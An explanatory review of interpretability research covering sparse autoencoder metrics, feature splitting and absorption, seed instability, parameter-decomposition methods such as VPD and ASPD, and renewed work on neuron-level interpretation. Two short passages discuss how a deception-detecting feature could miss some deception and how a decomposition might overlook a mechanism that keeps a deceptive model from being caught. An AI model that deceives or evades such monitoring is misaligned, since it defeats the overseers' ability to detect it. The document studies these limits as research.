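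To measure how much of the layer the dictionary captured, the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and looked at the model's loss:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

Here L_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero. The dictionary recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 entries recovered 94.5%.

In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and extracted millions of features (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). In a blog post of the same title, Willison highlights several connected with flattery, including one for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, but only 12 million were still in use after training. It contained entries for individual chemical elements that a smaller dictionary lacked.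 Engels and colleagues report that concepts that occur more often in text were more likely to have an entry, which suggests that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. They changed the training so that only 7% of the entries went unused. By the measure above, their SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but they considered that figure misleading. Setting the whole residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the original loss is 2.0 and zeroing raises it to 12, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.2 recovers 98%, even though a loss of 2.2 might be typical of a much weaker model.

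Another proposed measure of a reconstruction's quality is the fraction of pretraining compute it recovers. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and more computation gives a lower loss. Researchers replace the model's original activations with the reconstruction, measure the resulting loss, and work out how much computation, C*, a normally trained model would need to reach the same loss. The fraction recovered is C*/C, where C is the computation used to train the original model.

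When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the network, five sixths of the way through, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model with 10% of the training. This 10% is not the share of GPT-4 that the dictionary explained. An explanation based on the dictionary leaves out whatever made the predictions worse.

### The part that stays unexplained

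A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but apparently not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction errors of many SAEs for GPT-4 and found that it fit much better with a constant term, which represents the error that remains however large the dictionary is. Using this formula, they estimated the remaining error with 64 active entries at about 19% of the variation in the activations. They suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sum of a few directions cannot capture.

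Engels and colleagues examined this error, which they called dark matter, in SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They recorded the SAE's error on about 247,000 activations and tested how well a linear formula could predict the error from the activation. On typical SAEs, the formula predicted about half of the error. Pure noise would not be predictable, so the SAEs were missing something systematic. Small and large dictionaries reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

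The predictable half of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which fits the idea that it contains features not yet learned. The unpredictable half stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active entries was fixed. When the researchers trained new SAEs on the unpredictable half alone, the reconstructions were worse and the entries harder to interpret. Removing this half still raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. A more thorough search for the best active entries reduced it only slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more, so some of it may arise because SAEs treat each layer separately.

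### Splitting and absorption

The entries also change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 entries. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three, for letters, digits and encoded text, and their dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts.

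Splitting can be harmless, just as a map of countries and a map of provinces can both be accurate. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would settle on an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize. But Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active entry, without explaining anything. Increasing the size alone therefore can't lead to the right features, so something else has to determine where splitting should stop.

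Feature absorption is more troublesome. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for entries that track a word's first letter, since the right answer is always known. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S, but on "short" a separate entry for that word was active instead, although the model could spell "short" correctly. Ablating the "short" entry impaired the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the part of the entry that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The "short" entry had therefore absorbed the information about the word's first letter.

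The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles. If the SAE uses a separate entry for each, the penalty on the word "short" is 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them, with an activation of √2, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the combined entry is always correct for that word, and the SAE gets a lower penalty by leaving the general "starts with S" entry inactive.

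Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, absorption appeared, even though the features were still rare and represented as directions. The team also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. They then found it in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several dictionary entries share the absorbed information.

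This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an entry as an alarm. An entry for deception could look right on every example a person inspects, yet fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own entry.

### Other sizes, other seeds

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

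Some of the transferred entries improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they contained information that it lacked. Several hundred entries in the dictionary of 1,536, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the dictionary of 768. Other transferred entries made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information, until the researchers removed similar entries from the smaller dictionary. More surprisingly, some entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries in the smaller one, as if they were combinations of them.

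The sparsity penalty also encourages dictionary entries that combine features. If a network represents three colors and three shapes separately, six entries are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Fewer entries are then active at once, but the dictionary no longer shows that the network represents color and shape separately.

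To find out how common this is, the team trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. This meta-SAE represented each of the 49,152 entries as a sum of about four simpler entries from a set of 2,304. The parts of the Albert Einstein entry included science, famous people, Germany, and words beginning with a capital E. The simpler entries closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. The decomposition accounted for only 55% of the variation in the dictionary, so many entries were not just combinations of simpler ones. Still, the method has not found indivisible units, because the size of its units depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

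Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order. They changed only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. They then matched the entries of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the entries were shared, and only 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 entries.

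Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the entries in each had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched entries had explanations that predicted their activations well, so a person reading a single dictionary would have no reason to doubt them. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also produce plausible explanations. Agreement rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries, which researchers need for large models. The older kind of SAE, which uses a penalty instead of TopK, was more consistent, and earlier studies with small dictionaries of that kind had found agreement above 90%.

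### Stable subspaces and features with more than one dimension

Researchers have responded partly by changing the dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes several variants from 2025. Fel and colleagues tied dictionary entries to typical examples in the data, which leaves less to chance. Wang and colleagues ordered the entries and trained the SAE so that the first few, the first few dozen, and so on could each reconstruct the activation alone. Cho and colleagues trained SAEs on text that the language model had written, reasoning that some outside text is unlike anything the model would produce. All of these variants made dictionaries more consistent between seeds, but a method may consistently produce the same incorrect dictionary.

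To find out how much the instability matters, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and counted how often each entry reappeared. Most entries turned up in nearly all the SAEs or in almost none, and the average entry reappeared in about 75% of them. The unstable entries were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments or punctuation. Removing them also did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. The effect was much smaller than that of removing stable entries, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for the difference in frequency.

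The unstable entries from different seeds pointed into much the same region of activation space but divided it up differently. In an artificial dataset with known features, SAEs likewise found the region that the features occupied but not the features themselves. New dictionaries built from the most stable entries of many SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary dictionaries did.

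This answers part of the objection. An explanation that relies on the stable entries would probably still hold under a different seed. For the unstable ones, the reproducible part is a region with an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, or more than 450 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, which is too large to describe in a sentence. The result is also not evidence against absorption, since an entry can reappear in every SAE and still fail to activate on "short". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the stable regions as an example of structure that may hold at a higher level, but still describes SAE features as a non-unique decomposition.

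One reason for the different grids may be that some features have more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found circular representations in the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In GPT-2, a group of SAE entries for the days of the week also forms a circle. This circle resembles the one in networks that learned modular addition, where neither the cosine nor the sine means much alone.

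When the days of the week lie on a circle in activation space, an SAE can represent them well in many ways. It could use seven dictionary entries, one for each day, with one active at a time. It could also use four entries, pointing up, down, left and right, with at most two active. Rotating all four by the same angle would give another set that reconstructs the days just as accurately. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that SAEs trained with different seeds should be expected to learn different dictionaries whenever a concept has several dimensions, because several dictionaries are then equally valid.

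For such features, the natural part is the whole plane containing the circle, which a person can easily describe as "the day of the week". A standard SAE can record the points on the circle accurately, but its penalty counts each entry separately, and nothing in its training groups the entries for Monday and Tuesday as parts of the same feature. Other features may be harder to describe. Csordás and colleagues found layered, onion-like features in small recurrent networks. These features do not fit into any flat subspace, so even a dictionary of planes would miss them.

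## Splitting the weights into components

A dictionary of features describes the information in a network's activations, but not how the weights compute with it. The SAE entry for Arabic script, for example, doesn't show which weights detect the script or which use the result. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of its work on this problem, compares activations to a model's thoughts and weights to its code.

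A transcoder approximates a layer's output from its input, but it may compute that output differently because it is wider than the layer and has a different architecture. Parameter decomposition makes this less likely because it splits the weights themselves into components. The components add up to the original weights, and the sum of any subset is a set of weights that the original architecture can run.

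The approach assumes that a network needs only some of its weights on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The numbers that store it may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form one component of the weights. Removing that component should change the output when predicting the text requires the fact, and not otherwise.

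### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues called their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component contains one number for every weight in the network. APD trains the components so that they add up to the original weights, each one is simple (spanning as few layers and directions as possible), and only a few are needed for any one input. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It then keeps the k components with the highest estimates and trains their sum to reproduce the original network's output.

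In tests on three toy networks whose mechanisms were already known, APD recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One was the network that stores features in superposition, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers.

APD was also impractical. A thousand components take up a thousand times as much memory as the network. APD found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings. Researchers had to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network uses on an input. Gradients often poorly predict what happens when a component is removed.

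Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all of these problems with a method known as SPD. It splits each weight matrix W, the table of weights that turns one list of activations into another, into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …
(uvᵀ)x = (v · x) u

A rank-one piece measures how far the input x points in the direction v and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns contains about 2.4 million numbers, but storing one rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840.

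A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. In the pentagon network, W has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, would split it into at most two pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD with 20 pieces, five each came to represent one column and the other 15 shrank to almost zero.

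SPD also drops k and the gradient estimates. Instead, it trains a function to predict which pieces are unnecessary on each input, then removes random amounts of those pieces and checks whether the output changes. This worked on toy networks where APD had failed, but it had faults that only showed up on language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) corrected some of them with adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and used it to decompose a complete small language model.

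### How VPD works

VPD is designed to find components with four properties. They should be parameter-faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights, and minimal, meaning few of them are necessary on any one input. They should be mechanistically faithful, meaning the necessary components give the right output no matter which of the others are present. Each component should also be simple.

The method starts by writing every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, Δ:

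W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

The remainder makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

A second network, the causal importance function, takes in the model's activations on a passage of text and outputs a number g between 0 and 1 for every piece and every token. If g is 0, removing any amount of the piece should leave the model's output unchanged, and if g is 1, the piece has to stay. This second network is a transformer whose published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being explained. Its workings are opaque, but VPD tests its predictions.

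The tests use masks. Each piece is multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. VPD runs the model with the masked pieces and compares its predictions with the original ones. The comparison uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical.

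Five loss terms train the pieces and the causal importance function together:

| Loss term | What it penalizes | Property it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed predictions when r is random | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions when an optimizer picks r to do the most damage | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance minimality | High values of g | Minimality |
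| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are necessary on many tokens | Simplicity |
| Remainder size | A large Δ | Parameter faithfulness |

The frequency term is meant to keep one rank-one piece from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose a piece is necessary on eight tokens, four for each job. Splitting it in two would leave the total importance at 8. The frequency term multiplies each piece's count n by log₂(1 + n), which gives 8 × 3.17 = 25.4 for the single piece and 2 × 4 × 2.32 = 18.6 for the pair, so training favors the split. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error and doubt it is the best one.

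### Why every combination of removals matters

Take a network with a single weight, f(x) = 2x, and split the weight into three pieces: 2, 7 and −7. They add up correctly, but the last two cancel. These are the weights that result from keeping different amounts of them:

| Share of 7 kept | Share of −7 kept | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 2 |
| None | None | 2 |
| All | None | 9 |
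| None | All | −5 |
| Half | All | −1.5 |

If a weight of 2 is split into three pieces, two of which cancel each other, removing the canceling pair together changes nothing. A test that only removes them together would therefore wrongly count both as unnecessary. Testing every combination shows that removing just one of the pair does change the result, so all three pieces count as necessary and the importance penalty is 3. A single piece of 2 gives the same result with a penalty of 1, so training removes the canceling pair.

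The example also shows why random masks are too weak a test. With random values of r, the weight typically differs from 2 by about 2.9, but with the worst values it differs by 7. The gap widens as pieces are added, because random errors partly cancel, while an optimizer can choose masks that give all the errors the same sign. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial term, an optimizer could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

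Without this requirement, a decomposition could be a lookup table, like a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation. It would have one component for each training example, treated as necessary only for that example, and one more to make the sum match the original weights. The requirement rules this out because switching on a few of the supposedly unnecessary components would ruin the output.

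Passing the test also means that explanations can be combined. If one set of pieces explains the network's output on one sentence and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. In principle, explanations of single outputs could be combined this way into an explanation of the whole network.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

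The team applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They left out the tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers, so the decomposition covers 24 matrices with about 28 million weights. VPD had 38,912 pieces available and used 9,972 of them. An average of 205 were necessary per token, or 2.1% of those in use.

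How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on the masks. These are the results without the remainder, along with the pretraining compute recovered, the measure used earlier for GPT-4's dictionary:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
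| Every piece at strength g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% shows that the pieces add up to nearly the right weights, but it is weak evidence that the weights were divided well. The 11.8% is more relevant because it measures the model with only the pieces that the method marks as necessary, which predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. GPT-4's dictionary scored a similar 10%, but it replaced activations at just one point, whereas VPD replaced nearly every matrix in the model. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their training.

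Many of the pieces have a recognizable function. To measure this, the team showed a language model several passages on which a piece was necessary and one on which it was not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder entries, provided the team ignored values of g below 0.1.

The pieces also seem to avoid the feature splitting found in larger dictionaries. Decompositions trained with half, one, two and four times the original number of available pieces each used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count, while transcoders used nearly all the entries they had. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest. In a transcoder with about 4,000 entries, 57% had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000.

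### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers at once with either VPD's parts or transcoders. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did. This held whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or the total number of weights involved.

That comparison favored VPD because it had been trained to preserve the model's final predictions, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's output. VPD's lead disappeared when the transcoders were retrained on the final predictions too. The best transcoders with 16 active entries per layer then raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

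However, the retrained transcoders did well only on the kind of input they were trained on. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they instead received the slightly wrong activations produced by transcoders earlier in the model. Those trained on the wrong activations did badly on the original ones, apparently because they had learned to correct each other's errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. The evidence for VPD here is therefore its stability, as expected if its components carry out parts of the original calculation.

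### Attention spread over several heads

VPD treats the matrices in attention layers like any others, while SAEs and transcoders have had trouble with attention. A head decides where to look by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token. Splitting both matrices into pieces turns the head's score for tokens i and j into a sum over pairs of pieces:

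score = Σ (v_q · x_i)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

This leaves out an adjustment for the distance between the tokens. Each term is large only if the query piece responds to token i, the key piece responds to token j, and the two pieces match in that head. One pair can contribute to several heads.

One head in the model's second layer directs about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. In VPD's decomposition, a single pair of pieces produces this behavior in several heads. One piece is necessary on 97% of tokens and the other on nearly 100%. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

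Other pairs are more selective. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key piece responds to "it", so together they detect phrases like "it is". In "she is", the query piece is still active but usually unnecessary, because no key matches it. This crude detector sometimes makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six pieces or 150

The team also looked for the pieces behind single predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction, once by simply deleting everything else and once with random and adversarial masks. The table gives the probability of "her" with each set:

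| Set of pieces | Others removed | Others at random strengths | Others at the worst strengths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The set of six pieces is easy to interpret. Four carry the information that "princess" is female to "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these pieces, the model is more confident than usual. But they don't suppress the parts of the model that make other words more likely, so they fail completely when an optimizer adjusts the rest of the model.

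In a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team argues that this casts doubt on most circuits other researchers have published, since the usual methods don't use adversarial tests. The larger set is more trustworthy but much harder to understand. The team followed the two strongest routes through it and left most of its 150 pieces unexplained. Even this set only partly withstands adversarial testing, and the optimizer had just four steps to attack it.

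Running the same search on "The prince lost his crown" gave 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess set. The stripped-down version again had six pieces. Using only those six on the princess sentence, the model predicted "his", which suggests it defaults to the male pronoun unless something overrides it.

### Editing the model by hand

If a piece performs one job, changing it should change that job and little else. The team found a piece in the third MLP layer that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. They kept the direction the piece reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then completed emoticons as surprised faces, with no further training.

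They compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. When trained on ten examples, LoRA changed the model's predictions less than the hand edit did on nearby text, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit on both measures. The team had used the emoticon piece to find those examples, so LoRA benefited from the decomposition too. They picked this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so the result shows only that such edits can work.

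### Where the decomposition breaks

The main test of mechanistic faithfulness gives a mixed result. An optimizer that may adjust only the supposedly unnecessary pieces does more damage the longer it runs, so some combinations of these pieces matter a great deal. The divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8.

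Even a correct decomposition of a network with superposition shouldn't be expected to be perfectly robust. Each inactive mechanism adds a little noise, which normally cancels out, but an optimizer can break the decomposition by removing only the mechanisms whose noise is negative. VPD's evaluation limits this by making the optimizer use the same masks on many passages at once, so that it has to find general faults. The figures above include this restriction.

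Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a decomposition needs to be. They suggest that it should withstand the removals people are likely to make in practice. This is a sensible standard for editing a model, but a weak basis for claiming that some part of the model never affects a given behavior.

They also acknowledge that their circuits show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them. Finding that function requires understanding how pieces interact inside the neurons, which the team has only begun to study. They have no general measure of how simple a piece is. Runs with different random seeds agree only moderately. The best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. The team suspects that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

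Another concern, raised by a commenter on the forum post, is that VPD favors pieces that matter on few tokens, while the mechanisms people most need to find, such as one that keeps a deceptive model from getting caught, might be active on many. The previous-token pair shows that VPD can find pieces that are almost always necessary. It is less clear whether VPD would separate several such mechanisms running at the same time, since its penalties discourage frequent use.

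### Larger models

In the forum post, the team called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. The first results from outside the team are less encouraging for VPD itself. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. For VPD's pieces of the Gemma matrix, a language model correctly picked the odd one out of five passages 20% of the time, no better than chance. The pieces also overlapped heavily in the tokens they responded to.

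This may be partly due to how they trained VPD. They used 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion in the original run, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several settings need careful tuning for each new model.

Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD, scored 62% on the same test. It ties each rank-one piece to one entry of a sparse dictionary of activations and switches the piece on only when that entry is active. ASPD also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. Adding a similar training term to VPD improved its pieces, but they remained less readable than ASPD's.

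Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't train its pieces to add up to the original weights or to withstand arbitrary removals, because Cao and colleagues found that the training terms for these properties had mixed or harmful effects. They show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. ASPD's pieces are therefore easier to read in a large model, but they give less assurance that the model computes its outputs the way the pieces do.

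## Reading the neurons the network already has

Dictionaries and weight components are both learned in a second round of training, so the network may not compute its outputs the way these parts do. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the network's own computation. Reading them would require no substitute model and introduce no reconstruction error. Most researchers had given up on neurons by 2023, but several groups returned to them in the autumn of 2026.

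### How neurons fell out of favor

Early studies of image models found many neurons that matched recognizable things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treated neurons as the building blocks of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, but also found neurons that fitted no single description. The best known, labeled 4e:55, fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to the original description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

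The team also published a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its output over a set of neurons that mostly detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing information about cars in the dog neurons, where later neurons could read it back out. That interpretation grew into the superposition hypothesis. Some people came to treat superposition as another word for polysemanticity, although it is only one possible explanation for polysemanticity. That confusion prompted the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

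Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, wrote a description, and then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. This worked for about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, by the team's most generous measure. Anthropic (2023) likewise concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

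### From cats and cars to V shapes

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejects most of this evidence, including the parts he helped to produce. He argues that neuron 4e:55 responds to a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both narrow to a point. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he spotted this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

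The new description has some merit because it predicts responses that "cats and cars" does not. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It doesn't fire for a Doberman's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes suppress it. If the network had packed cats and cars together at random, we would have no reason to expect the neuron to respond to flames. But on October 30 Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This is a weaker claim than calling the neuron a V detector, and cat legs fit the shape less obviously than cat faces do.

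Cammarata also takes back the interpretation of the car-and-dog circuit. Storing a feature among unrelated neurons is useful only if some later neuron recovers it, and he reports that nothing in InceptionV1 recovers a feature from that combination. The circuit was the only one of its kind the team showed, and he knows of none published since.

He proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition, drawing on a 2021 paper he worked on. During training, a neuron begins responding to new things, each close to something it already responds to. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step is easy to follow, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

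If superposition explains why a neuron responds to seemingly unrelated things, one of its triggers gives no clue to the others, and researchers have to untangle the network before they can study it. If recursive generalization explains it, the triggers are related, and a closer look should show how. Cammarata, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, describes a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 strings and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the strings and found words containing "pr". Translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

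He doesn't claim that every neuron in every network is easy to interpret. He blames the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on flaws in its architecture, which newer designs have removed. The same argument may be the best reply to *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which reported in 2025 that neurons were a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, another early image network. It found that principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand.

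### What 1.7% and 90% measure

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can take. A ReLU neuron has only a positive pole. Qwen's neurons are of a newer type, SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the residual stream h:

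a = SiLU(w_gate · h) × (w_up · h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The first factor acts as a gate. It is close to zero when its input is strongly negative and close to the input itself when that is strongly positive. The second factor can have either sign. The neuron then adds a times a fixed output direction, w_out, to the stream:

| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation a | Effect on the stream |
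|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | Adds a lot of w_out (positive pole) |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | Subtracts a lot of w_out (negative pole) |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | Almost none |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | Almost none |

The two strong cases can occur on quite different texts. A neuron could therefore have two unrelated functions, one at each pole, and still count as two successes in the audit. If the 90% applied to each pole independently, both poles would pass in only 81% of neurons.

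The 2023 figure counted whole neurons in a much older and smaller model, and it used a different test. GPT-4's description had to predict the neuron's activations, whereas the audit checks whether the things that activate a pole belong together. A neuron can easily pass the audit and fail the prediction test. Cammarata describes one that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. The description "the Titanic" mispredicts the weaker activations, but the audit can still count the neuron as having one main job. Some of this neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool missed the connection because it used only the text before each token.

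Comparing results on the same model is fairer. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, now using modern AI tools, finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise from 1.7%. Better tools and a looser standard could both explain it, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. GPT-2's neurons barely go negative, so counting their positive and negative sides separately makes little difference.

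### Tests on one large model

Cammarata's essay was informal. The measurements followed in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and had a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Goodfire benefits from the conclusion that networks are readable, but it has less obvious reason to favor neurons over other parts, since it also published the work on parameter decomposition.

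Tigges and colleagues describe three ways neurons could have failed as units of analysis. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable function, so that only clusters or directions would be meaningful. The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly might be too varied for any short description. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when the neuron fires.

Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and one shared expert runs on every token. In each layer, the team kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

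This 2.9% effect is probably not negligible, though they call it modest. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a loss 4.8% above the original matched that of a model with about a quarter of the training. The relationship between loss and training may be different for Qwen.

Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description of only those extremes covers most of what the neuron does. Such descriptions are therefore least reliable for weak activations, which are the great majority.

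To find out how many functions a neuron has, the team traced which earlier neurons drive it on a given text and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the texts by these connections and called each group a mode. Two passages on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same causes and effects in both, even if the passages look unrelated to a person. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the team accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

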